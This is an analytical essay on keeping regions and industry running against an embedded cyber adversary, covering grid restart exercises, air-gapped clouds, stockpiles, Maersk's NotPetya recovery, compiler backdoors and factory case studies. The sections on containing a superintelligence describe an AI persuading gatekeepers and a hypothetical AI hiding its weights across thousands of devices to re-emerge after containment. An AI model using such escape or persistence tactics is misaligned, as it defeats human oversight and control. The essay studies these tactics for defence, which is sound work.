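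DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested a black start under attack. It started the RADICS programme in 2016, hoping to restore power within seven days of an attack too severe for power companies to recover from on their own. It held seven exercises, most of them on Plum Island, off New York, where it built a small working grid cut off from the mainland's.

Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) describes the fourth exercise, held in November 2018. In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month. More than 100 people took part over seven days. Grid operators from real power companies had to restart two small utilities from diesel generators and supply one vital building, while a team of hackers tried to stop them. On the sixth day, the hackers knocked out one utility. By the end of the seventh day, the operators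 had restored power to the building through the other utility.

We can't judge from the result how likely a real restart would be to succeed, because the defenders were almost bound to finish just in time. The organisers made the attacks harder whenever the defenders did well, since easier attacks would have taught them less. The problems during the exercise are more informative. Researchers lost a whole day investigating what looked like an attack but turned out to be a harmless fault. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect where power was flowing. When a tool needed adjusting, its makers had to wait an hour or two for a ferry. In a real attack on many places, a grid might wait days for one of the few experts.

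The tools are well suited to defending against an embedded adversary. Some ignored all digital signals from the grid and measured the electricity directly, so false readings could not affect their measurements. The teams communicated over local networks with no link to the internet. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports that staff from power companies and the National Guard ran the tools themselves in the last exercise, which lasted five days in October 2020. An isolated region would also have to rely on its own staff, because it can't bring in the tools' inventors.

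DARPA also found that if a grid's control software is lost, engineers may spend weeks building a new model of how power will flow through tens of thousands of points. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a prototype that does the calculation in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. Storing such a laptop and never connecting it to anything could add a great deal of strategic depth.

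The US Department of Energy has continued the exercises under the name Liberty Eclipse. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a five-day event with over 300 people on the island, using its standalone grid and its own communications. This is probably the closest rehearsal for an air-gapped region, but the island has no city to supply. Nobody has shown that a region of several million people could restart its power, water, telephones and payments together while an adversary interfered.

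### Clouds built to run alone

A modern region also needs computing, and an ordinary cloud region is poorly suited to isolation because its customers may depend on services elsewhere to log in or change their settings. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia also affected customers in other parts of the world, because some of Amazon's worldwide services ran from there.

Cloud companies build versions of their clouds that never need an outside connection. Amazon opened one for American intelligence agencies in 2014, and Google sells a system that customers can install in their own buildings and run with no link to Google or the internet. Each has its own login system, management software and staff. A region with such a cloud could keep its hospital records and power-market software running while isolated.

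Updates are the weak point. The provider prepares them on its own connected network, and someone carries them across the gap or sends them through a one-way link. Before installing an update, the cloud's operators check its digital signature, which proves that the provider signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. But an intruder in the provider's network could have tampered with the file before it was signed. In 2020, thousands of customers of the American software company SolarWinds installed signed updates that contained Russian spies' code.

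A disconnected cloud that installs each update immediately therefore has nearly the same software risk as a connected one. The air gap lowers β, the share of failures with a common cause in the earlier formula, only for attacks that need a live connection. Installing updates a month after everyone else helps, for the same reason that AWS staggers its own updates. The delay leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, but these are less dangerous in a system that outsiders can't reach.

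Operators can run updates on a separate test system with its clock set forward to catch code that lies dormant for longer than the delay. They can also accept only the updates they need. A disconnected cloud is worth having, provided its owners treat updates as the main way for an attacker to get in and guard them accordingly.

### Whether any gap can hold a superintelligence

All these precautions assume an adversary that is very capable but not unimaginably so. Some people doubt that any barrier would hold an AI system far more intelligent than humans. Vermeer and Heitzenrater put forward the opposite hypothesis in a RAND report and summarise it in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey physics and mathematics, so engineers can build defences on limits that intelligence does not remove.

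In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan grows more capable, they move their secret keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and adopt encryption that quantum computers can't break. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

The one-time pad is the strongest example of the argument. Suppose AIvan intercepts the five letters XQZBK. One key turns them into "dawn" plus a blank, another into "night", and others into every other possible five-character message. Since the key was random, all of these keys are equally likely. The intercepted letters therefore contain no information about which message is right, and being cleverer would not help AIvan find it.

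But the pad protects the message only in transit. AIvan could read it on Bob's computer before Bob encrypts it, or persuade Alice to hand over the key. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could get around its defences through people, but argues that persuasion doesn't always work and that each attempt risks exposing the attacker. It claims only that such defences would take the AI time and effort to overcome and give the defenders a chance to respond, as distance used to do.

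An obvious objection is that humans have already defeated these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap, and shielding and encryption are useless once someone inside has been fooled into helping. In games that began in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text alone, to release it, and he sometimes won. A superintelligence should be more persuasive. There are also far too many systems to protect, from water plants to weapons, and little sign that governments would protect them in time.

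Vermeer and Heitzenrater's best answer is to require several people to approve any dangerous action, or to split a key so that no one holds all of it. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, by contrast, each decided alone. If an AI has a 30 percent chance of deceiving any one person, and the chances are independent, it has a 2.7 percent chance of deceiving all three people in a group. The AI also risks being reported. If half of those who aren't fooled report the attempt, there is about a 73 percent chance that at least one of the three will. After attempts at two plants, the chance that nobody has reported one is below 8 percent.

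It is optimistic, however, to assume that the approvers err independently, because three people who look at the same forged screen will probably make the same mistake. The formula for common-cause failures applies to people as well as to data centres. If a fifth of the deceptions that would fool one approver would fool all three, the adversary's chance of success rises from 2.7 to over 7 percent. The approvers should therefore check by different means. One could read a gauge at the pump, another could telephone the hospital on a separate line, and a third could compare the request with a paper schedule. They also need a way to raise the alarm that the adversary can't block.

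A more serious weakness of requiring several approvals is that it works poorly against hidden tampering, though it works well against persuasion and bribery. Nobody at Natanz had to knowingly approve an attack. An engineer who carries in a tampered update believes it is an ordinary one, and three engineers who sign for it believe the same. To guard against hidden tampering, a plant needs fewer and slower deliveries from outside, and machines with mechanical limits that no software can override.

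So the objection rules out an air gap that nothing can cross, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't need one. An air gap with several independent approvers would probably slow a superintelligence, and would almost certainly slow the kind of adversary we would expect from today's models. Nobody knows how long it would hold, because only human attackers have tested such defences.

### When the adversary is already inside

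An air gap does not remove an adversary that is already inside. A program that entered a plant's controllers before the plant was isolated may attack on a set date or when it loses outside contact. The Australian Signals Directorate lists harmful actions that happen before isolation, or are triggered after it, among the reasons operators must be able to rebuild.

Isolation still prevents such an intruder from sending out data, receiving new instructions or downloading better tools. Unless the plant has processors powerful enough to run an AI, the intruder is only a program following instructions written in advance. If the staff have replaced the pump it was meant to disable, it can't get a new target. The staff, meanwhile, can learn, improvise and switch to manual control.

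Suppose a country has 100 large waterworks and the adversary is already in the control systems of 20. If the country isolates all 100 at once and half of the adversary's hidden programs work without guidance, it loses 10 waterworks, at least for a time, and keeps 90. Without isolation, the adversary could fix the programs that failed and use its remaining access to enter the other 80, so the losses would keep growing as long as the attack went on.

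The benefit shrinks if the adversary has had years to prepare, because it could have entered more plants and tested its programs while it could still watch the results. It also shrinks each time a memory stick crosses the gap. Isolated plants will depend on memory sticks to exchange any data, and the machines that scan the sticks for malicious code may be missing updates. The plants also lose the help of outside security teams who might have spotted the intruder.

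Isolation therefore stops the opponent from adapting, which makes it much easier to fight, but it can still do great damage on its first attempt. Staff who suspect that their controllers are compromised can run the plant by hand, though for most plants in the SANS survey, the time they can do so is either two days or unknown. After that, they need clean software and spare equipment to replace the controllers.

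## Offline reserves and rebuilding from trusted copies

An isolated plant or region depends on what it has stored. An offline reserve is a stock of goods, spare parts, software or records kept where no network can reach it. Grain is used up as people eat it, but an intruder cannot alter it remotely. One disc of software can restore any number of machines, provided the intruder had not already altered the software when it was copied.

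### How long goods last

For goods, a defender can estimate how much time a reserve provides:

endurance = stock ÷ (rationed use − isolated production)

Isolated production is what a country can still make with its outside connections cut. Stock is measured in days of normal use, while rationed use and isolated production are measured as shares of normal use. Suppose a country holds 90 days of food. With no production, cutting use to 60 percent of normal stretches the stock to 150 days. If local farms and factories also supply 30 percent of normal use, the stock has to cover only the remaining 30 percent and lasts 300 days.

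A small increase in production can replace a lot of storage. Raising local output from 30 to 40 percent of normal would make the same stock last 450 days instead of 300, and at 60 percent the stock would never run out. Gaining those 150 days from storage alone would take 50 percent more stored food. If output were only 10 percent, the stock would last 180 days.

A region with 300 days of food may still fail much sooner, because it can last only until the first essential item runs out. These figures are invented:

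| Item | Stock in days of normal use | Rationed use | Isolated production | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 90 | 60% | 30% | 300 days |
| Diesel | 100 | 50% | 0% | 200 days |
| Insulin | 60 | 100% | 0% | 60 days |
| Water treatment chemicals | 30 | 80% | 20% | 50 days |

This region can last 50 days before its water treatment chemicals run out. Doubling its food would not extend that, and doubling the chemicals would add only ten days, because the insulin would then run out. Some supplies have substitutes, such as fuel to boil untreated water, but insulin has none.

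Spare equipment doesn't fit the formula, because a grid may need no spare transformers for years and then ten in one night. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues note in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023) that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. If an attack destroyed one and the region had no compatible spare, even 300 days of food would run out before a replacement arrived.

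### What Finland and Switzerland keep

Finland has one of the most deliberate reserve systems. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain because of the war* (2026) reports that the state's stock of food grain would cover nine months of normal consumption, and fuel stocks at least five months. The agency's fund holds about €2 billion, or roughly €350 per resident, most of it in stockpiles.

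Finland also grows all the food grain it needs. If it lost half its harvest and did not ration, a nine-month grain reserve would last 18 months. Other things would probably run short first. The agency wants better backup systems for water, more domestic vegetable protein, more secure supplies of fertiliser, and grocery shops that keep working during disruptions. An intruder could stop the water supply and the shops' computers without affecting the grain reserve.

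Switzerland depends more on imports. According to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Range of compulsory stocks*, it holds two to four months of food, depending on the product, and four and a half months of petrol, diesel and heating oil. It has five to six months of drugs against infection, four months of vaccines and three months of strong painkillers. Some companies voluntarily store other essentials, such as yeast and uranium fuel rods.

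About 280 private companies own and manage the Swiss stocks, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*, and they rotate the goods through their normal sales. This keeps food and medicine fresh cheaply, but the reserve sits in working warehouses, where the companies probably track it by computer. An intruder may be able to delete the records of which warehouse holds which goods, though not the goods themselves. A printed list, updated every month, would greatly reduce this risk.

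Reserves can also fall short of the target. During the recent oil squeeze, Switzerland had 72 days of aviation fuel instead of the required 90, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels*. The target is based on average sales over three earlier years, and demand had since grown sharply. The shortfall would hardly matter in peacetime, but a defender who entered 90 days in the formula would overestimate how long its reserves would last by a quarter.

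Releasing the goods also takes time. The Federal Office for National Economic Supply says companies can generally get medicines released within one to two weeks of applying. That is fast enough for an ordinary shortage, but in an attack the company might be unable to send the application, or the office might be unable to read it.

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency describes such problems in *Scenario on the use of military force against Finland* (2026), a fictional war scenario written to help companies prepare. In the scenario's first three months, before any missile strikes, computer faults, power cuts and changed routes slow the ports and make it harder to rotate stocks. After Russia attacks, most filling stations get no deliveries. Between six and twelve months into the crisis, the country uses up its emergency stocks faster than it can refill them.

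The early trouble at the ports is the part of this story closest to the case of an embedded adversary, because missiles do much of the damage. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) says that stockpiles would give businesses time to change what they produce. Distance also gave the Soviet factories time in 1941.

Stored food and fuel help only if they reach people. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on surviving global catastrophes and lists decentralised storage of food and fuel among the things that help. If an intruder is in the transport system, a depot within walking distance is more useful than a larger one 300 km away, provided that local officials can open it without permission from the capital and staff can pump the fuel by hand.

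### Food after the fertiliser runs out

The endurance formula treats local production as constant, but farms need fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, which also run out. Moersdorf and colleagues studied how harvests would change if a worldwide loss of electricity stopped industry. They list coordinated cyberattacks as a possible cause, along with solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and extreme pandemics.

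A statistical model relates yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. Without the industrial inputs, modelled yields fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers ration what is left in store. Once the stocks are gone, yields are 35 to 48 percent lower. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

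In the first year after a worldwide loss of infrastructure, harvests would be bad but not unheard of. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical country's worst harvest between 1961 and 2023 was down about 30 percent, mostly because of drought. But a country can import food after a drought, whereas in a worldwide loss its suppliers would have poor harvests too.

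*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much trade would remain. The model starts with actual trade in the same four crops and cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. In the model, most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. The losses are fairly similar across countries because farms everywhere use industrial inputs, and the biggest exporters tend to use the most.

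This estimate is probably too low. The model leaves out prices and the wider disruption of industry. It also assumes that a country whose harvest falls by 40 percent will still export 60 percent of what it used to, although a frightened government might well export nothing. But the estimate is too pessimistic for an attack on one country, because farms elsewhere would keep producing and the main difficulty would be unloading the ships.

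Falling yields can greatly shorten endurance. Suppose a country has nine months of grain, cuts consumption to 80 percent of normal, and still harvests enough to cover 70 percent. By the formula, the grain lasts seven and a half years. If the harvest drops to 55 percent after the first year, it lasts only about three and a half. A reserve of fertiliser and farm diesel would delay that drop, so it can extend the food supply as much as a reserve of food.

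Few countries hold nine months of grain, and Jehn and Mulhall's team note that food stocks seldom last longer than a year. Rich countries could stretch theirs by eating the maize and soybeans they now feed to animals. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States' large reserves would give it time to scale up other kinds of food even if every crop failed. But the paper assumes undamaged infrastructure, which an embedded adversary would attack.

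### One server that was switched off

In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread around the world from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It hit some 7,000 companies that did business with Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Adam Banks, who was in charge of Maersk's computer security, recalls that only 8 of the 3,492 computers at its Copenhagen headquarters still worked. The internet telephones didn't work either, and Banks had an assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper.

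Maersk still had its ships and cargo, but the systems for booking, port gates and cargo information failed, according to BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory*. A national stockpile could become unusable in the same way.

Maersk's worst loss was its directory, which recorded every user and machine and what each could access. Without it, restored computers could not check who was allowed in. Maersk had kept copies on servers around the world that constantly updated one another. Bekker (2018) explains that nobody had planned for a single failure that would wipe them all at once.

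One server survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Bekker, drawing on *Wired*'s reporting, puts it in Ghana. Banks puts it in Lagos, Nigeria, as does Maersk's later security chief in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, and these two company officials are probably right, since they had to deal with it. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect it. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks.

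Maersk had other backups that NotPetya had not touched, but the index of their contents was on an infected server. A waterworks that stores its software in a safe should keep the index there too.

Microsoft broke the encryption on the infected machines, but technicians would have had to unlock each one separately. Banks chose to rebuild the Windows systems from scratch instead, which he believes saved another eight to ten days. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Full recovery took three months.

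Maersk recovered this fast because outside companies and services were still working. Deloitte and IBM sent 10,000 people to join Maersk's technical staff of 2,000. When shops ran out of memory sticks, Maersk sent the new software through the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks. Its staff kept in touch on WhatsApp. In an attack on a whole country, those companies would be busy with their own networks, and the jet might not have clearance to fly.

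### Backups that contain the intruder

NotPetya began doing damage almost as soon as it arrived, so a server that had been off for two days was clean. An embedded adversary would have been in the directory for months, so that server would have contained its hidden accounts too.

A backup is clean only if it predates the intrusion. Suppose a waterworks copies its control software every night and keeps each copy for 90 days. If the intruder got in 100 days ago, all 90 copies contain its changes. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for five years, and to recover from an intrusion that long, the waterworks would need copies more than five years old. Keeping one copy a month for six years would take 72 cheap hard drives. But the last clean copy would lack five years of security fixes and any software changes made for repairs and new pumps.

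It is better to store programs separately from data, so that staff can reinstall the programs from originals and then load recent settings and records. An intruder may have changed the settings and records too, for instance by raising a pressure limit, so staff should compare them with printouts or with the plant itself. They can also use a hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. If they print the hash when they store the file, they can check years later whether the file has changed, but not whether it was clean when they stored it.

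Staff have to replace cryptographic keys rather than restore them, because an adversary that copied a key before the attack can still use it after the rebuild to read messages or sign false updates. Preferably, staff generate the new keys on a machine that has never been online and deliver them by hand.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that ordinary backups may not be trustworthy after an attack. It asks operators who plan for three months of isolation to keep tested offline copies of their firmware (the software built into devices), settings and procedures, and to store spare equipment where they can reach it quickly. Operators need to test the copies on separate machines, because connecting a backup to the live network could infect it.

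### A compiler that hides its own tampering

All this assumes that the originals are clean. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that computers run. A careful defender might store the source code, read every line and compile it again. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why that would not be enough. He described an attack in three steps:

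1. The attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's source code looks innocent, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both alterations into the new version.
3. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both alterations from the compiler's source code.

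From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but the secret password keeps coming back. Programmers normally build each version of a compiler with the previous one, so every new version inherits the tampering. A defender could rebuild an entire system from source code that experts had checked and still reinstall the adversary's backdoor.

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a way to detect this in 2005 and proved that it works in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler from a different source. Suppose a defender suspects compiler A, has its source code, and can also use an unrelated compiler, B:

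1. The defender compiles A's source code with B. The result, C, consists of different machine code from A, because B translates differently. But it should do the same job as A, because it comes from the same source code.
2. The defender uses C to compile A's source code again. Call the result D.
3. The defender compares D with A, bit by bit.

If A is uncorrupted and compiles itself into an exact copy, D should be identical to A, because A and C are versions of the same program and should give the same output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's trick, D will differ from A, because B never put the trick into C. Wheeler used the method to expose a deliberately corrupted compiler for the programming language Lisp, and showed that it was practical for GCC, a large and widely used compiler.

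A match shows that A's machine code corresponds to its source code, provided that B does not contain the same trick, even if B has other faults. To defeat the test, an adversary would have to compromise both compilers and make B recognise A's source code. This would be a lot of work for human attackers, but a capable AI system could tamper with many compilers at once.

A defender rebuilding software can reduce the risk of using a tampered compiler by choosing an old one. An AI system that first ran in 2026 cannot have altered a compiler on a disc that someone locked away in 2010, or the old computer stored beside it. A few such machines would be a cheap and valuable part of an offline reserve. The old compiler may not be able to compile modern source code, in which case engineers would have to build several successively newer compilers and check each one.

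Wheeler's method does not look for flaws in the source code. If an intruder has hidden one there, even an uncompromised compiler will carry it into the compiled program, so somebody still has to read the code. The method also checks only the compiler, and engineers then have to use that compiler to rebuild the operating system and everything else.

The biggest gap in the test is hardware. Every step runs on a processor that could have been designed to misbehave. A modern chip has billions of parts too small to see, and nobody can recompile it. Disk drives and network cards also contain small computers with their own firmware. A drive with tampered firmware could supply the clean version of a file for the comparison and an altered version when the plant starts up.

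Repeating the test on computers of different makes and ages makes it less likely that they all have the same hidden fault, just as using two cloud providers lowers β. But it doesn't show that the controllers installed in a waterworks are free of faults. Chips are much harder to tamper with than software, because the adversary needs access to their design or manufacture and can't change them after delivery, so altered firmware is the more likely danger.

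Spare hardware is safest if the defender buys it early. In the Finnish scenario, shortages lead some organisations to buy from unofficial sellers, and equipment that may have hidden access enters the market. A controller stored in a sealed box for ten years may be slow, but an adversary that arrived last year has had no chance to alter it.

### Copies that wait for the network to return

A trusted rebuild means restoring a system from hardware and software that the defender knows the adversary has not altered. Even if a country rebuilds all its vital systems this way, the adversary may survive on machines that nobody thought important.

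Gruetzemacher gives a hypothetical example of how an AI could return once containment ends. Before defenders contain it, the AI splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many phones and other household devices. It also leaves a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the model and gives it instructions the AI wrote beforehand. The model might run very slowly across so many devices, but it would have information about how its first attempt failed.

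The storage would be easy. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a standard storage technique, an AI could spread it over 10,000 devices so that any 1,000 of them were enough to rebuild it. Each device would hold 54 megabytes, about as much as a dozen photographs. To destroy the model, defenders would have to clean more than 90 percent of the devices.

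Whole copies of the model may be harder to get rid of. A 64-gigabyte memory stick can hold one, and if defenders found 99 percent of 1,000 such copies, ten would remain. But a copy on a memory stick can't run until somebody plugs it into a computer capable of running it.

Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a limited safe mode until checks are complete. A government could also reconnect one district at a time and watch for unusual traffic. This would catch a copy of the AI that became active during the reconnection, but not one that stayed inactive until the whole country was back online.

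The safest course is to leave the old networks disconnected permanently and replace the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks this would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts any government would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. A hidden AI would keep quiet, and the longer nothing happened, the harder it would be to justify leaving working equipment switched off.

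Maersk's recovery allows a very rough estimate of how long rebuilding would take. If 12,000 technical staff reinstalled 49,000 machines in ten days, each handled about four. At that rate, 100,000 technicians would need more than three years to reinstall 50 million computers, but only about 12 days to reinstall the 500,000 most important ones. A country should therefore decide beforehand which machines matter most and store clean software for them.

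Maersk could reinstall software on its existing computers, which is easier than replacing them. A country that wanted to replace its computers would need millions of new ones, from factories that the adversary had not infiltrated.

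## Industry that can run without outside networks

Reserves run out unless factories refill them, and a country at war also needs its factories to make far more weapons than in peacetime. Soviet industry did this after 1941 with little more than machines, workers, power and raw materials. A modern factory also depends on networks to receive orders, send instructions to its machines and book deliveries.

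No country has cut all its industry off from outside networks to see how much it could still produce. The nearest evidence comes from companies that had to work without their computers after an attack. Some kept almost everything running, while one made nothing for five weeks.

### Four companies and sectors that lost their computers

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The hackers also flooded a call centre with calls, wiped computers and ruined devices that linked the substations to the control rooms. Staff went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the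 Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that every customer had power again within three to six hours.

The companies took much longer to regain their control systems. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the worst-hit companies ran by hand for months because they could not trust their networks. They kept the power on for about as long as Australia's CI Fortify plan asks operators to last in isolation, but they could still draw power from the rest of Ukraine's grid.

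Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, lost thousands of computers to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Hydro says that four of its business areas, including smelting and energy, still produced at close to normal levels, but with much more manual work. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that it was running at 50 percent of capacity that week. By 12 April, Hydro put the unit's average "value creation" at 85 to 90 percent. The unit's building systems business recovered more slowly. Argus Media reported it at about 60 percent when the extrusion plants had reached 85 percent. The attack cost Hydro about 800 million kroner.

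Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker, shut down its computer systems after a cyberattack at the beginning of September 2025, and its factories made no vehicles that month. Total British car production fell by 27 percent, to the lowest September figure since 1952, according to the BBC's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack caused UK car production to slump*. In its results, JLR (2025) says it initiated the stoppages itself.

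JLR's production did not return to normal until mid-November, about ten weeks after the shutdown began. Between October and December, JLR sold 59,200 vehicles to dealers, 43 percent fewer than a year earlier (JLR, 2026), although American tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models explain some of the fall. Sales to dealers rose to 95,300 in the next quarter (JLR, 2026).

Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, also disconnected its network during a ransomware attack. Asahi Group's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) says the attack struck at about 7 a.m. on 29 September 2025 and the company disconnected four hours later. This stopped the attack from spreading but shut down every system in the data centre. The attackers had not directly affected the systems that ran the breweries. Drinks Intel reports that many breweries still stopped because nobody could process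 or ship orders.

Asahi's staff began taking orders by hand two days later, in person, by telephone and by fax. All six breweries were soon working again, though at first they made only Asahi's main beer, Super Dry. Electronic ordering returned in early December and delivery times were normal by February. Jiji Press' *Asahi Group's Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* reports that the company was shipping all its products again by April and had lost nearly 40 billion yen.

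It is hard to say how much Asahi sold in the meantime, because the published figures conflict. Asahi Group puts revenue for October to December at a little over 80 percent of the previous year's for beer, about 70 percent for soft drinks and about 90 percent for food. These figures are a better guide than a spokesperson's statement in November that shipments were at 10 percent of normal, reported by Insurance Journal (2025). The 10 percent figure cannot describe the whole business over that period, and may have covered only some products or orders.

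| Case | Output without normal systems | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid companies, 2015 | Power back for all customers in 3–6 hours | Months in manual mode at the worst-hit companies |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Close to normal in most units, 50% in the worst | Worst unit at 85–90% after about three weeks |
| JLR, 2025 | No vehicles for five weeks | About ten weeks |
| Asahi, 2025 | About 70–90% of the previous year's revenue | Four months for deliveries, six for the full range |

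### What made manual work possible

Ukraine's substations had breakers that people could close by hand and staff who knew how to do it. At some Hydro plants, long-retired workers came back to help run the machines the old way, and people worked from printed orders. Asahi's customers still had fax machines, and the company kept the paperwork manageable by starting with only one of its beers.

A car factory is much harder to run on paper. Each car needs thousands of parts, which must reach the right point on the line at the right time, and the next car may need different ones. Factories can make this easier by building only one standard model, as many did in the Second World War, but they would need to prepare the design and parts list before losing their computers.

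An old breaker that can be worked by hand is useful in an emergency, but old software can delay recovery, especially if few people understand it. Tetsutaro Uehara, a professor of information technology, told Insurance Journal that a patchwork of old systems from years of acquisitions had slowed Asahi's recovery.

Grids in richer countries might be harder to restore after an attack than Ukraine's. SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Robert M. Lee, founder of the industrial security company Dragos, made the same point in SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*, although he expected an attack on those grids to do less damage.

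A country would face harder conditions against an embedded adversary than those in any of the four cases. Hydro, JLR and Asahi had electricity, telephones, banks and outside experts throughout, and the criminals who attacked them wanted money. The attackers operated the machinery itself only in Ukraine. The cases are good evidence that a factory can often keep working without its office systems, but much weaker evidence about a factory whose machines and suppliers are under attack at the same time.

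### Why isolating one factory is not enough

Suppose a factory needs one part from each of 50 suppliers, and each supplier has a 95 percent chance of being able to work offline. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 50 can work offline is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. On average, two or three suppliers will fail, and the factory's managers can't know in advance which ones. For the factory to have a 90 percent chance of getting every part, each supplier would need a 99.8 percent chance of being able to work offline.

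Few suppliers could honestly promise that. It is easier to stock parts and have a second supplier for each. If two suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting all 50 parts |
|---|---|
| One supplier for each part | 8% |
| Enough stock of 40 parts, one supplier for each of the other 10 | 60% |
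| Two suppliers for each part | 88% |
| Enough stock of 40 parts, two suppliers for each of the other 10 | 98% |

A second supplier helps much less if both suppliers share a weakness. If a fifth of failures have a cause that stops both, such as the same control software, the 88 percent chance falls to 56 percent. With only one supplier for each part, a shared weakness improves the factory's odds. If all 50 suppliers used one program and nothing else could go wrong, they would all work 95 percent of the time and fail together the other 5 percent. Those odds would look excellent, but an adversary could stop all 50 by attacking that one program.

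A substitute supplier also needs spare capacity. When Asahi's deliveries failed, bars and shops turned to its rivals. Sapporo increased production, but Kirin had to adjust shipments of some products to keep its main ones available. Beer drinkers accept a different brand fairly readily, but an army cannot put another company's fuse in its shells unless someone has already tested that it fits and works.

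Stocks cover less time when output rises. A factory with 90 days of parts at its normal pace has 45 days if it doubles production. A stock large enough to keep society supplied may therefore be too small for mobilisation.

A stopped factory also harms its suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack on JLR harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. Many suppliers could still make parts, but JLR was not building cars. Before it restarted production, JLR worked to restore its invoicing and clear a backlog of payments, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). An isolated country would need a way to keep small suppliers paid while banks and customers were offline, or those suppliers might go out of business before it reconnected.

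### The inputs that are hardest to isolate

The US Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergency response, CESER, runs a programme to find and remove digital weaknesses in the energy supply chain. It notes that nearly every operation now relies on hardware, firmware, software and services from others (CESER, 2026). Chips, machine tools, control software and specialist maintenance are probably the hardest of these to replace domestically.

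Chips are much easier to store than to make. Sealed chips keep for years, and a factory's spares might fit in a cupboard. But a new chip plant takes years to build, and the most advanced plants need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A country could more easily supply itself with older chips, which more plants can produce and which are good enough for most industrial controllers and many weapons.

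Machine tools cut and shape metal, including parts for other machines. Some manufacturers fit them with a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it, to stop buyers from passing it on to banned countries. Only the manufacturer can unlock it. If the factories that the Soviet government moved to the Urals had used such tools, restarting them would also have required a code from the supplier, who might have been abroad or offline.

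Control software often depends on its maker or a contractor. A program may check its licence over the internet, and the only up-to-date copy of a machine's settings may be on a contractor's laptop. A plant can fix both problems fairly cheaply in advance by buying licences that need no online check and keeping current copies of the settings in a safe.

Specialist maintenance is harder to secure because much of the knowledge is in the heads of the manufacturer's engineers. They often diagnose faults remotely, and in a crisis every customer would want them at once. A factory can train its own people and keep printed manuals, but its staff will still be unable to fix rare faults.

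Which of these matters most depends on how long isolation lasts and what the country is trying to do. Over three months, most existing chips and machine tools will keep working, but an expired licence or an unfamiliar fault can stop a production line in the first week. A country that wants to expand production will also need new machines and controllers.

### Engineering out the worst failures

Perfectly isolating so many suppliers is unrealistic, so it makes sense to decide which failures a country could least withstand. Idaho National Laboratory, where engineers wrecked a generator by remote command in 2007, has developed a method for this called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. The method suits the case of an embedded adversary because, as the laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* explains, it begins by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker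 will get into the network.

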